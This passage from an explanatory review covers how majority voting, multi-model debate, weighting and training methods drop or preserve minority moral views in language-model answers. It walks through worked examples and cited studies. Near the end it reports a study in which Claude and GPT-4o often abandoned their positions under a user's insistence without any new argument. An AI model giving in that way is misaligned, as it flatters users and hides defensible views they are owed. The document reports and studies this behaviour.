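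Models are trained on a great deal of Reddit and might remember a post's verdict, so GPT-4o-mini rewrote every post in neutral language. The researchers then asked the same model three times whether each rewritten version still looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as one. With the original posts, models' judgments matched people's much less closely when over 90% of commenters condemned the poster than when over 90% supported them, probably because models tend to side with whoever is telling the story. After rewriting, the match was nearly equal in the two cases.

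But conflicts that do not resemble the forum's usual posts may be unusual in other ways. In addition, the commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten ones. Two groups of readers, one for each version, agreed on 86–92% of questions about who was involved and what had happened, so the rewriting preserved the basic facts, but it may have removed cues such as a boastful tone that turned commenters against someone. Some of the gap could therefore come from the change of text rather than a difference in moral outlook.

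### A worked audit

An audit of a single question can show which step lost each view, as in this example with invented figures. Someone writes: "Years ago my sister lent me money. She has forgotten about it, and she is much better off than I am. Do I have to remind her?" A random sample of people gives three answers, and a panel finds all three defensible. The tester then draws 40 samples from a model, each defending one view.

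| View | People | Samples | Share of samples | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, a debt stands even if the lender forgets it | 55% | 34 | 85% | 100% |
| Not now, but repay her when you can afford to | 30% | 6 | 15% | 0% |
| No, help between sisters is not a debt | 15% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The samples contain two of the three views, so their coverage is 2/3. The winning answer contains one, so coverage after the vote is 1/3. Validity is 1 in both cases, because the model never gives a view outside the reference set. The distance from the human proportions is

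before the vote: ½ × (|0.55 − 0.85| + |0.30 − 0.15| + |0.15 − 0|) = 0.30

after the vote: ½ × (|0.55 − 1| + |0.30 − 0| + |0.15 − 0|) = 0.45

The model lost the view that help between sisters is not a debt, and the vote removed the advice to repay later, which fell from 15% to zero. The model accounts for 0.30 of the final distance of 0.45, and the vote's removal of that advice accounts for the other 0.15.

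The model could give the missing view up to about 7% of the time and still plausibly omit it from all forty samples. If the model gave it as often as people do, 15% of the time, a set of forty samples would omit it only about once in 700 tries. The model therefore clearly gives the view less often than people do, although a different wording of the prompt might still produce it.

Comparing 2/3 with 1/3 also means comparing several answers with one. A single random sample would have a coverage of 1/3 too, so the vote changes only how many users read the advice to repay later, from 15 in every 100 to almost none.

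This audit should report coverage alongside distance, because a small distance can hide the loss of a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of people who split 70/20/10 and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model omits a view that one person in ten holds. Voting can even reduce the distance. If people split 95/5 and the samples split 70/30, voting lowers the distance from 0.25 to 0.05 while removing the minority view.

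### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have applied different selection rules to a model's sampled answers to moral questions and used a human reference set to count the views each rule loses. Several come close. Ahmed and Elafifi compared selection rules on the same stored samples, but they scored quality on general questions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) compares rules by how well they protect minorities and uses data from the Moral Machine, the experiment on self-driving cars, but its votes come from people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) has a model write answers to moral questions for a study of voting rules, and deliberately includes near-duplicates. The researchers specified which moral outlook each answer should express, so the answers cannot show how often a model would produce each view unprompted.

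The closest evidence is in the appendix to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, where Russo and colleagues list each model's average gap from human judgments at two temperatures. Their prompt asks for the verdict before the reasons, so at temperature 0 a model that answers directly will give its likelier verdict nearly every time. A majority vote over very many samples would return the same verdict. All ten models were further from human judgments at temperature 0. The increase ranged from 0.03 for a Qwen model to 0.12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average gap rose from 0.29 to 0.35. By this rough measure, about five sixths of the gap at temperature 0 was already present at the higher temperature.

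That estimate is the best available, but it is rough. Temperature 0 only approximates a majority vote, and does so less well for the two reasoning models in the list, which work through a problem before giving a verdict. The models chose between two verdicts, so the estimate also can't show the loss of a third position, such as changing the subject. The models are old, too. The list includes GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, but nothing from 2026.

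A direct test would need no new technology. It could run as follows:

1. Choose about 300 moral questions. Most should be contested, but some should be settled, such as whether a man may take money from his confused father's account.
2. Build a reference set for each question before drawing any samples, so that the model's answers cannot influence it.
3. Draw 100 free-text answers per question from each of several models, 20 for each of five wordings, and store them all.
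4. Apply every rule to the same stored answers. The rules should include one random answer, a vote by verdict, a vote by reason, a vote by embedding cluster, and a model's own choice of the most consistent answer.
5. Have people mark which views each chosen answer expresses, without telling them which rule chose it.

The main result would be the coverage of a random answer minus the coverage of the winning answer, averaged over the contested questions. Repeating each selection many times on different subsets of the stored answers would show how many defensible views reach at least, say, one user in twenty. The settled questions would show the benefit of voting, since a vote should raise validity there by filtering out careless answers. If the developer has released a model's earlier training stages, running them through the same steps would show whether training or the vote removes more defensible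 views.

The number of questions matters more than the number of samples. Suppose the vote lowers coverage by 5 percentage points on average, and the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. A study would need about 280 contested questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Most of the effort would be the human work of building and checking that many reference sets.

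## Pooling answers from several models

A tester who finds only one view in a model's samples may find another by asking a different model. Pooling eight models' answers raised coverage on OvertonBench from 0.39 to 0.69. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the mixed panel's gap from human judgments was 0.22, slightly smaller than any single model's. But a user sees the extra views only if the method of combining the answers preserves them.

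Suppose five models rate, from 0 to 1, how acceptable it is to lie to the dying father about the divorce, and their ratings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Procedure | Result | Effect on the two low ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Count private verdicts | 3 to 2 for the lie | They stay visible if the developer publishes the count |
| Average the scores | 0.54 | They produce a lukewarm rating that no model gave |
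| Discuss until the models agree | Perhaps 5 to 0 for the lie | They vanish unless someone saved them |

### Counting private votes

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, measured how often models disagree on moral dilemmas. From about 3,300 "Am I the Asshole" posts, they took the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When two models answered without seeing each other's verdict, they agreed in 53% to 66% of cases, depending on the pair. A second model therefore gave a different verdict on at least a third of these unusually contested dilemmas.

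Models differ less often on a broader set of questions. The five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* were divided on 21 of 100 scenarios. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed. A four-to-one split leaves six agreeing pairs and a three-to-two split leaves four, so about 15 of the splits must have been four to one. A majority vote on the divided scenarios would therefore usually have hidden the verdict of a single model. With reasoning switched on, the average rose to 6.7 pairs, which suggests that verdicts vary less across a panel of models that reason first, although the statistical evidence is weak. Models' reasons may also overlap more than people's do, since *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models agreed with one another on moral grounds more than human annotators did.

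Pooling answers from several models can restore a missing view to the samples, but a majority vote may still keep it out of the reply. If four models always advise the lie and a fifth always advises telling the father, 20 samples from each give a pool in which 20% advise the truth, and a majority vote still chooses the lie. The 20% also depends on which models the developer chose. Adding three more models that share the fifth one's view would raise it to 50%, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the father or about ethics.

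### Averaging scores

An average hides disagreement in a different way. A panel split evenly between ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as a panel whose members all answer 0.5, so readers cannot tell from the average whether the members firmly disagreed or were all unsure.

A forecasting study suggests that this matters in practice. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) formed 498 committees from 25 models and tested whether more varied committees predicted events better. They measured variety by comparing the models' written reasoning on 350 unrelated questions. On the FutureX-Past test, which often asked for a set or a ranked list, the combining rule had to choose one of the committee's answers. Among committees of similar size, the more varied ones tended to score higher on this test (correlation 0.21). On the Bench to the Future test, which asked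 for probabilities, the rule took the median of the committee's answers, and the correlation was −0.01.

Chetlapalli and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the answers are combined. If five models estimate the chance of an event at 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the median is 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 if the highest estimate drops to 0.65. When the rule has to pick one answer from several, an unusual model can change the outcome. The explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differ in their questions and scoring.

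Picking models for variety was not a reliable way to choose a committee in advance, and committees of the most dissimilar models did no better than a vote by all 25. A committee of three representative models narrowly beat the full 25, scoring 0.302 against 0.296 on one test and 0.810 against 0.800 on the other. However, the method of breaking ties could change the score on the first test by about 0.05, which is more than the gap between the two groups. Forecasts also differ from contested moral ratings because they turn out right or wrong.

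### Weighting models by their agreement with the group

Some methods give more influence to models that seem reliable. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, did this for 42,501 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole". Each model rated the conduct from 0 to 1 under five headings, including justice, deontology (the ethics of duty) and utilitarianism. The method assumes that each rating reflects a hidden label, either acceptable or unacceptable, and then alternates between two steps:

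1. Estimate the probability that each hidden label is "acceptable" from all the models' ratings.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each model's typical rating for acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and how widely its ratings scatter.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. In the first step, each model's rating a multiplies the odds:

odds of "acceptable" = prior odds × Π f₁(a) ÷ f₀(a)

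Here f₁(a) is how likely that model is to give the rating a when the conduct is acceptable, f₀(a) is the same likelihood when the conduct is unacceptable, and Π multiplies the ratios for all the models. A model has more influence if its ratings reliably distinguish acceptable from unacceptable conduct.

Yuan and colleagues' estimates show how unequal this influence can be. Suppose only GPT-4o mini and Llama 2 13B vote, and the prior odds are even.

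| GPT-4o mini's rating | Llama 2 13B's rating | Plain average | Weighted probability of "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 15% |

The result follows GPT-4o mini both times. The calculation doesn't test whether its moral reasoning is better. The method infers the hidden labels from the group's ratings and uses those labels to estimate reliability, so a model that often disagrees with the group counts as unreliable.

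The weighted method is the right way to handle noise. When Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, a plain average followed the fake model more closely than it followed any real model, while the weighted method gave the fake model little weight. The weighted method also rightly produced no usable consensus for four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another.

Reducing a model's influence because it disagrees with the group is wrong when the model has a good reason to dissent. A model that always holds that one must not lie, even to the dying, would often contradict the group on questions of honesty. Because the method estimates one set of reliability figures per model, this model would also lose influence on questions about money and childcare. Yuan and colleagues say that they seek coherence rather than correctness, and they distinguish a plausible alternative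 view from a conceptual misunderstanding. In practice, however, they identified misunderstanding by low agreement with the group. They then retrained Llama 2 13B's representations of the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism" to match the consensus, which raised its agreement score on deontology from 38 to 59 out of 100. The model may well have misunderstood deontology, but the score could have risen in the same way if the retraining had removed a defensible interpretation.

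The same difficulty arises with human annotators. Munir and colleagues point out that an annotation project can raise its agreement score by removing annotators who disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, adds that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could reflect different values or one person misreading the post.

A developer could distinguish a principled opponent of lying from a random rater by estimating reliability only from settled questions, such as whether a man may take money from his confused father's account. The random rater would get many of these wrong, but the opponent of lying should get them right. The developer could then reword the contested question and check whether the dissenting model keeps its verdict and gives a relevant reason. If it does, its disagreement with the group is no reason to reduce its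 weight.

### Discussion among copies of one model

Discussion can shift moral judgments even when every participant is the same model, though it may seem fairer than weighting because each model can defend its view. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In the solo condition, a model wrote an argument about a dilemma and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus, and then each rated the act privately. Some dilemmas were personal, like the footbridge dilemma, and others were impersonal, like flipping a switch that kills one person but saves several.

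Groups gave higher ratings to acts that harm one person to benefit more people. Overall, the odds of a rating above any given point were about 36% higher in groups (a shift of 0.31 in log-odds). The odds were about 81% higher for personal dilemmas (a shift of 0.59) and did not change significantly for impersonal ones. Gemma 3 had the largest shift, at 1.65, and GPT-4.1 had the smallest, at 0.57, which appeared only in groups of three.

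Human groups show a similar shift, which earlier research attributed to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues offer other explanations for the models' shift: some groups gave less weight to moral rules, and others treated strangers and familiar people more impartially. The evidence for these explanations is hard to interpret, partly because the paper reports some increases as positive numbers and others as negative ones. The solo condition allowed only one answer, so a single model that reconsidered six times might have shifted as well. In one published transcript, two copies of a model discussed a parent whom an enemy forces to give up one of two children. One copy's rating of the choice rose from 2 to 7 while the two mostly praised and extended each other's points.

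### Debate among different models

A group of different models starts with more views than a single model does, so pooling their answers can lose more of them. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine to five models from different developers: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek. Each model voted privately. If the votes differed, all five saw one another's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds. The models agreed on 364 dilemmas in the first vote and on 947 by the end.

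To compare the votes with people's, the researchers estimated how much each of nine features, such as a victim's age, changed the chance of being spared. They then averaged the differences between the models' estimates and those from the original human experiment.

| Feature | Distance from people, first votes | Distance after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| Number of lives | 0.064 | 0.258 |
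| Social status | 0.010 | 0.169 |
| Age | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Gender | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| Average of all nine | 0.209 | 0.315 |

Pooling the first votes worked fairly well because the models' leanings partly cancelled out. Their preference for sparing humans over animals ranged from 0.14 to 1.00, and the average was close to people's. After debate, all five models' figures were above 0.95. But pooling did not beat every individual model. Qwen's first votes were only 0.111 from people's, though the distance grew to 0.320 after debate.

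After controlling for model, topic and message length, a model that began in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote as one that began in the majority. The debate therefore acted much like a majority vote that also led minority models to switch to the majority's position. A plain majority of the first votes would also have turned graded preferences into all-or-nothing decisions, so part of the increase from 0.209 to 0.315 may come from that step rather than from the debate.

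Todorov and colleagues decline to call the later decisions morally worse. They are right to be cautious, because people's answers in the Moral Machine favoured sparing people of higher social status, and a model that moves away from that preference hasn't obviously made a mistake.

Theories of debate mostly concern questions with a correct answer. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, discussion leaves a model's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged, so the gains come from voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this result alongside a proof that debate can beat a vote under other conditions. Even when debate doesn't change the average belief, it can eliminate disagreement. If belief in one view starts at 60% and every debate ends in complete agreement, 60% of debates will settle on that view and 40%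 on its rival, but someone who reads only the conclusion of one debate will see only one of the views.

The order in which models answer also affects how often they agree. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, Claude and GPT-4.1 gave the same private verdict in 66% of cases. They agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could read its verdict, but only 40% of the time when the order was reversed. When both answered simultaneously in every round, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in no more than 3.1% of cases. GPT-4.1 could appear easy or hard to sway depending on the procedure, so unanimity in a sequential discussion is poor evidence that the models agreed independently.

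### Facts that disappear during discussion

A view can also weaken because the group stops mentioning the facts that support it. If nobody repeats that the father once said he would always want to know, the case for telling him looks weaker. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, traced such losses in 710 everyday moral conflicts on which people disagreed and 1,044 questions drawn from news stories. They gave each participant some of the facts, assigned it a yes or no position, and ran three rounds of discussion. In the main tests, all participants were copies of one model.

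As the models' positions converged, facts dropped out of the discussion. On the moral conflicts, groups of GPT-4.1 lost 54% to 65% of the facts that mattered most to the question, depending on which participants could read one another's messages. Groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 23%. The study's headline loss of up to 72% comes from the news questions. On those, GPT-4.1 lost 68% with full discussion but only 19% over three rounds without interaction, so most of the loss came from the discussion.

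The models did not keep their assigned positions either. In 66% to 76% of cases involving moral conflicts, the group's final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Telling copies of a model to argue for different sides may therefore add variety only briefly. Instructions to be stubborn kept the positions more varied but barely helped preserve the facts. Mixing models from different developers reduced the loss of facts but did not prevent it. On the news questions, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions.

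These figures count facts that appear in the participants' replies, so a fact counts as lost if nobody repeats it, even if everyone still has it in the conversation history. A user who reads only the final replies would not see that fact.

### What to save

Anyone who pools answers from several models should save each model's first answer in full, with its reasons, before that model sees any other answer. Asking the model again later can't recover its first answer, because its account of its position may already reflect what the others wrote.

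The practitioner should also publish the full count for each model. Suppose five models give 20 answers each, and the total is 60 for the lie and 40 for the truth. Each model might have split 12 to 8, or three models might always advise the lie and two always advise the truth. Someone who repeatedly sampled just one of the five would find both views in the first case but only one in the second, however many samples they drew.

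If the models then discuss the question, the record should include which ones changed their verdict and what they had just read. A model that switches after reading that the father asked for the truth has responded to a reason, but one that switches after seeing four votes against it may only have responded to the count. In the second case, the model's first answer should still be available to the user.

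## Methods that keep minority views visible

A developer who has stored every sample can show users the smaller groups of answers with almost no extra work. To recover views that don't appear in any sample, the developer needs better prompts, data about people, or further training.

### One answer from each group

After grouping the samples, a program can return the most central answer from each group, along with the number of samples in that group. For the first set of twenty answers about the dying father, the user would read the case for lying (9 samples), for changing the subject (7) and for telling him (4). Coverage rises from 1/3 to 3/3 without any new samples. The user has more to read, though the program can shorten each answer to a position and its main reason.

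The counts need a clear label saying that they are counts of the model's sampled answers, because a reader could take "9 of 20" for a poll of people or a grade for the advice. A small lead can also reverse when the model is sampled again. If the model's underlying shares are 45% for the lie, 35% for changing the subject and 20% for the remaining answer, changing the subject would outnumber the lie in about a quarter of new sets of twenty. The order in which the answers appear should therefore not depend on the count. Someone also has to check the small groups for misreadings, and a view stays hidden if the grouping merged it with another.

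### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling to counter the effect of raters' preference for familiar text. The method asks a model for several answers in one request instead of sending many requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a prompt for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The program can then show the whole list or use the stated probabilities to draw one joke at random. A request for a single joke tends to return the model's most likely joke every time, but even the most likely list of five will normally include other jokes.

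Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, and asking for the list seems to account for most of the variety in the answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o produced 93% of the valid answers under the plain request and 87% under verbalized sampling. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 94%.

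The probabilities matter only if the program draws from the list, and their accuracy varies. Jang and colleagues found that models estimated public opinion much better in one request than by simulating respondents one at a time. But in *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that the probabilities a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote in verbalized sampling were as inaccurate as its ordinary samples. The median list was 0.71 from the target in total variation distance.

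Verbalized sampling uses one longer reply, which usually takes less compute than twenty separate ones. For the question about the father, a developer could ask the model for five answers that thoughtful people might defend, then request a full version of each distinct one. The developer can leave the model's stated probabilities out of the reply.

### Sampling human values

Russo and colleagues, who measured the gap between models' and people's judgments of everyday conflicts, also tested a way to close it. Dynamic Moral Profiling gives the model a different set of values each time it answers:

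1. Count how often each of 60 values appears in people's explanations of their verdicts.
2. Adjust these frequencies for each topic, while keeping them fairly close to the overall pattern.
3. For every answer needed, draw a profile at random from the topic's frequencies. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma and explain its verdict using that profile.

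For the father, one profile might be compassion 0.6, harmony 0.3 and care 0.1, and another might be honesty 0.5, respect 0.3 and integrity 0.2. The two would probably lead to different advice.

Russo and colleagues report that the average gap from human judgments fell by 64.3%, from 0.22 for the mixed panel of models to 0.08. The models' ten most-cited values made up 51.3% of their mentions, down from 81.6% but still well above the human figure. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement, so the detailed list of values seems to matter.

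Developers should expect a smaller gain than the test showed, for two reasons. The researchers took the value frequencies from all the explanations in their data set, including those for the dilemmas they tested. The gap for the most disputed dilemmas also fell further than chance should allow, from 0.31 to 0.05. With 32 samples, even a model that matched the commenters exactly would miss their split by about 0.07 on average.

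The method needs a large collection of human explanations for similar problems and a separate request for each profile. It also produces variety only across many answers, so a majority vote would remove most of that variety. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users often see a single reply, and they suggest combining several perspectives in it.

### Simulating the groups in a population

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate how a country's people would divide on a question that no survey has asked. Their system works in five steps:

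1. A model picks the attributes that matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. The program forms every combination of these attributes, estimates its size from public statistics, and has a model remove implausible combinations.
3. For each remaining group, a model describes a typical member and writes several different perspectives that such people might hold.
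4. A model reads each perspective and assigns a probability to every answer option.
5. The program averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

The test covered 28,763 combinations of survey question and country. Wu and colleagues scored the estimates by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of proportions match and increases as they diverge. The average distance was 0.27 to 0.29, depending on the model, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for *Modular Pluralism*, an earlier method that uses a separately trained model for each community.

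In 57% of the pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. The new method improved most on the older methods in these pairs, where the older methods put too much probability on one option. It gave more probability to the less popular answers that people had actually chosen. Where people mostly agreed, its estimates stayed about as concentrated as those of the other methods, so it did not spread probability everywhere. In one example where no option had more than 30% support, the distance between its estimate and people's actual answers was 0.019, compared with 0.169 when the model answered for the country directly.

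Writing several perspectives per group preserves disagreement among people with the same attributes, and it brought the results much closer to the real answers of matching groups in survey data. With only one perspective per group, the distance from those answers rose from 0.27 to 0.38 for one of the models.

The full run took about 17 hours, roughly as long as the method with community models. On a small set of health and environment questions, it took three times as long as that method because building the groups takes a fixed amount of time. The output is a set of percentages for multiple-choice options. A developer could use the written perspectives to find missing views on the father's question, but would still have to turn them into advice.

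### Adding a model for each community

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) trains six small models on news and social media from the political left, centre and right, and has a larger model consult them. To show a range of views, the larger model summarises all six comments. To answer from one perspective, it picks the comment that fits best. To match a population, it answers once after reading each comment, and the program averages the results:

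combined probabilities = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the larger model's set of answer probabilities given community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population.

On a set of everyday situations with known relevant values, the summaries covered 28% and 50% more of those values than the strongest alternative for the two main models tested. Telling a model to reflect diverse values did not reliably help, and often produced a stiff "on one hand, on the other" reply. A developer can also add a community later without retraining the larger model. *Narrowing the Horizon* reports that specialised models can also preserve a broader range of proposed responses to climate change.

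The benefit may not carry over to newer models. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon et al., 2026) used the method to predict the most common survey answer in groups defined by attributes such as religion or income. Qwen3-32B was right 39.3% of the time with the method and 56.6% with a plain prompt naming the group. Two other recent models also did worse with the community models than without them. The method also depends on which communities are chosen. Six models trained on political media may omit the concerns of a hospice chaplain, and each new community needs its own text and training.

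### Rewarding an answer for the views it covers

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains one model to set out several views without a special prompt. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Apart from a small bonus for format, the score is roughly

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness

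For coverage, each view in the answer can match only one reference view. Uniqueness is the fraction of the answer's views that remain after the program merges near-duplicates. The training raises the reward in steps, but a simplified example shows what it encourages. Suppose the reference set for the father's question holds five views.

| Answer | Coverage | Uniqueness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
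| Three of the five views | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| The same three, one of them stated twice | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| The same three, plus two that nobody could defend | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| All five views | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

The uniqueness term keeps answers short. Without it, they kept growing during training because padding increased coverage. But the reward doesn't penalise indefensible views, so it doesn't protect against false balance.

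The table below compares the trained model with prompted ones. The "reference views" column gives the average estimated probability, out of 100, that an answer contains a reference view. The last column comes from an adapted version of OvertonBench that uses a Gemini model instead of human raters.

| System | Reference views | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for a range of views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
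| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Community models with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for a range of views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training greatly improved the small model. But GPT-5.4 scored highest on the test that differed from the training data, so a developer with access to a strong model may do as well by prompting it as by training a small one. The trained model also has an advantage in the first column, where the reference views come from the same collection as its training data. A language model wrote those views and people reviewed them, and according to the paper's ethics statement, they may lean towards the values of majority groups.

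### Training a model to keep the proportions

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, start from a base model and train it on part of a collection of more than 90 tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as survey answers, poems and random numbers. They keep the other tasks for testing. Each training text opens with a description of the task, followed by several outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict each output from what precedes it. For an output x, the penalty is −log p(x), where p(x) is the model's probability of x. If people divide in proportions q, the average penalty is

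−Σ q(x) log p(x)

A model trained on answers that divide 45%, 35% and 20% does best by reproducing that split, whereas a model rewarded for the best answer does best by always giving the most common view.

One result from the World Values Survey shows that ordinary post-training can leave almost no probability for any answer except the model's top choice. Models predicted some of a person's survey answers from that person's other answers. The usual assistant version of Gemma 3 12B chose the right answer 40.4% of the time, nearly as often as the Spectrum-tuned version, at 42.6%. But the assistant version's average penalty was 4.10, compared with 1.36 for the Spectrum-tuned version. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 1.7% and 26% for the person's real answer.

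The newly trained model had a lower penalty than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and mostly tied with it on free text. The method requires access to the model's weights and does not train the model to hold a conversation, so it suits a system that generates candidate views for another model to present.

Arabi and colleagues keep the assistant and correct its sampling. A developer states the target proportions in the prompt, the model draws a group of answers, and each answer earns

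score = 2 × (target share − share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is for 45% of answers to advise lying to the father, 35% changing the subject and 20% telling him, but of 64 samples, 60 advise lying, 3 changing the subject and 1 telling him. Each answer that advises lying scores −0.97, each that advises changing the subject scores 0.64, and the one that advises telling him scores 0.40. The next round of training therefore favours the two rarer answers. If every answer in the group got the same score, the model would learn nothing, because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, which would leave zeros.

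One to three hours of training on a single graphics card brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers much closer to the target percentages. When prompts stated how a country had answered an opinion question, the model's distance from those percentages, after allowing for chance, fell to 0.04 or less, compared with 0.25 at the best temperature setting. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell slightly, by 2.1 points. When the prompts left out the percentages and the model had to infer them, training still removed more than half of the error. The method works only where a program can list the possible answers, so free-text advice would first need reliable labels.

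*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) groups verbalized sampling and Spectrum Tuning together as ways to widen the set of answers developers train on. A developer could thus use a prompt that takes little compute to collect rare views, then train a model to keep them.

### Stereotypes, long lists and small groups

Training a model to sample from its stated distribution doesn't check whether the proportions are right, and simulated groups may repeat clichés about older or religious people. Wu and colleagues warn that their plausibility filter can also remove real minority groups. They calculate group sizes as if attributes were unrelated. If 20% of people are over 65 and 10% belong to a strict religious community, their formula puts 2% in both groups, but the true figure is about 3.3% if a third of that community is over 65. When giving advice, it is safer to present the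 argument against lying without claiming that a certain sort of person would make it.

A list of views can also make good advice hard to find. The user has a father in a hospice and perhaps an hour before the next visit, and one clear suggestion may help more than five evenly weighted paragraphs. Ratings by GPT-5.4 offer some evidence against this worry. On a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 4.37 when it was prompted for a range of views and 4.73 after the coverage training. But a model's ratings are weak evidence of whether a grieving person could use the answer. The most practical remedy is to open with a suggestion and then give the reasons someone might choose differently.

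If a model samples answers in proportion to how many people hold each view, a strict rule against lying that 3% of people hold would reach about 3 users in 100. That is more than a majority vote would allow, but most users would still not see it. Giving every demographic group equal weight doesn't solve this, because a view held by 3% of each group still averages 3%. Wu and colleagues found equal weighting slightly more accurate than population weighting, but apparently because their estimates were worse for the larger groups, so the result doesn't show that equal weighting is fairer. A small but defensible view reaches every user only if the reply includes it regardless of how many people hold it.

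### Disagreement after the user pushes back

A model may give a balanced first reply and then lose that balance in its next one. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that pluralism depends on how a model handles disagreement during a conversation. It says a model should acknowledge the limits of the view it gives, name the conflict with other reasonable views, and change its position only for a reason. Suppose the user reads the three options and answers, "I've thought about this enough. Just tell me lying is fine." The model can agree that the lie is defensible and still mention that the father might want the truth. If it replies only that the user is right, it drops the other views even though the user gave no argument against them.

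The paper tested this with conversations in which the user stated a contested view and then insisted on it without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Human coders judged that only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's were based on a reason. Claude noted the limits of the view it gave in 25% of first replies and 12% of second replies.

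The study is small, both models are old, and the coders counted unclear cases as giving in to pressure, which probably makes the models look worse. Its test design is still useful because anyone who measures coverage can add one insistent message and measure again. None of the sampling methods above addresses this loss, because each deals with a single question.

### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on what the user needs from the answer, and one family can need all four of these.

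| Situation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can check the answer | Vote | Does my divorce change my share under his will? |
| Informed people differ for good reasons | Set out the range | May I lie to him about my divorce? |
| The user states the values to apply | Follow them | I never lie. What can I say to him? |
| The system has to act | Apply a rule fixed in advance and disclose the dissent | An AI agent must answer his text message |

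When an answer can be checked, agreement among samples is useful evidence that it is correct, and the user can confirm it with the will or a lawyer. A single message may raise both factual and moral questions. Whether bad news would worsen the father's pain is partly a medical question, and a system can settle that part by vote before addressing the moral choice.

For the original question, the reply should cover the defensible positions and still be short enough to use. It might read:

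> You could avoid the subject without lying, by telling him you are all right and then asking about him. Some people would go further and tell him the marriage is fine, because he has no time to work through the grief. Others would gently tell him the truth, because he asked and has a right to know. The choice might depend on whether he has ever said he prefers hard truths, and whether someone else may tell him first.

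The reply presents changing the subject first because it avoids both telling a lie and delivering the painful news, even though it appeared in fewer samples than lying did. The counts can go behind a link, along with an explanation of what they measure.

Developers should test whether a model follows the values its users state. Kim and colleagues prompted ten models to answer as someone who embraces or rejects a given value. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 changed their answers little, especially when prompted to reject kindness towards others, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed much more. When a prompt combined five values of different strengths, the strongest one largely determined the answer. A user who writes "honesty matters most to me, but I can't bear to hurt him" may therefore get a reply about honesty alone. The system should show where the two values conflict and look for an option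 that respects both.

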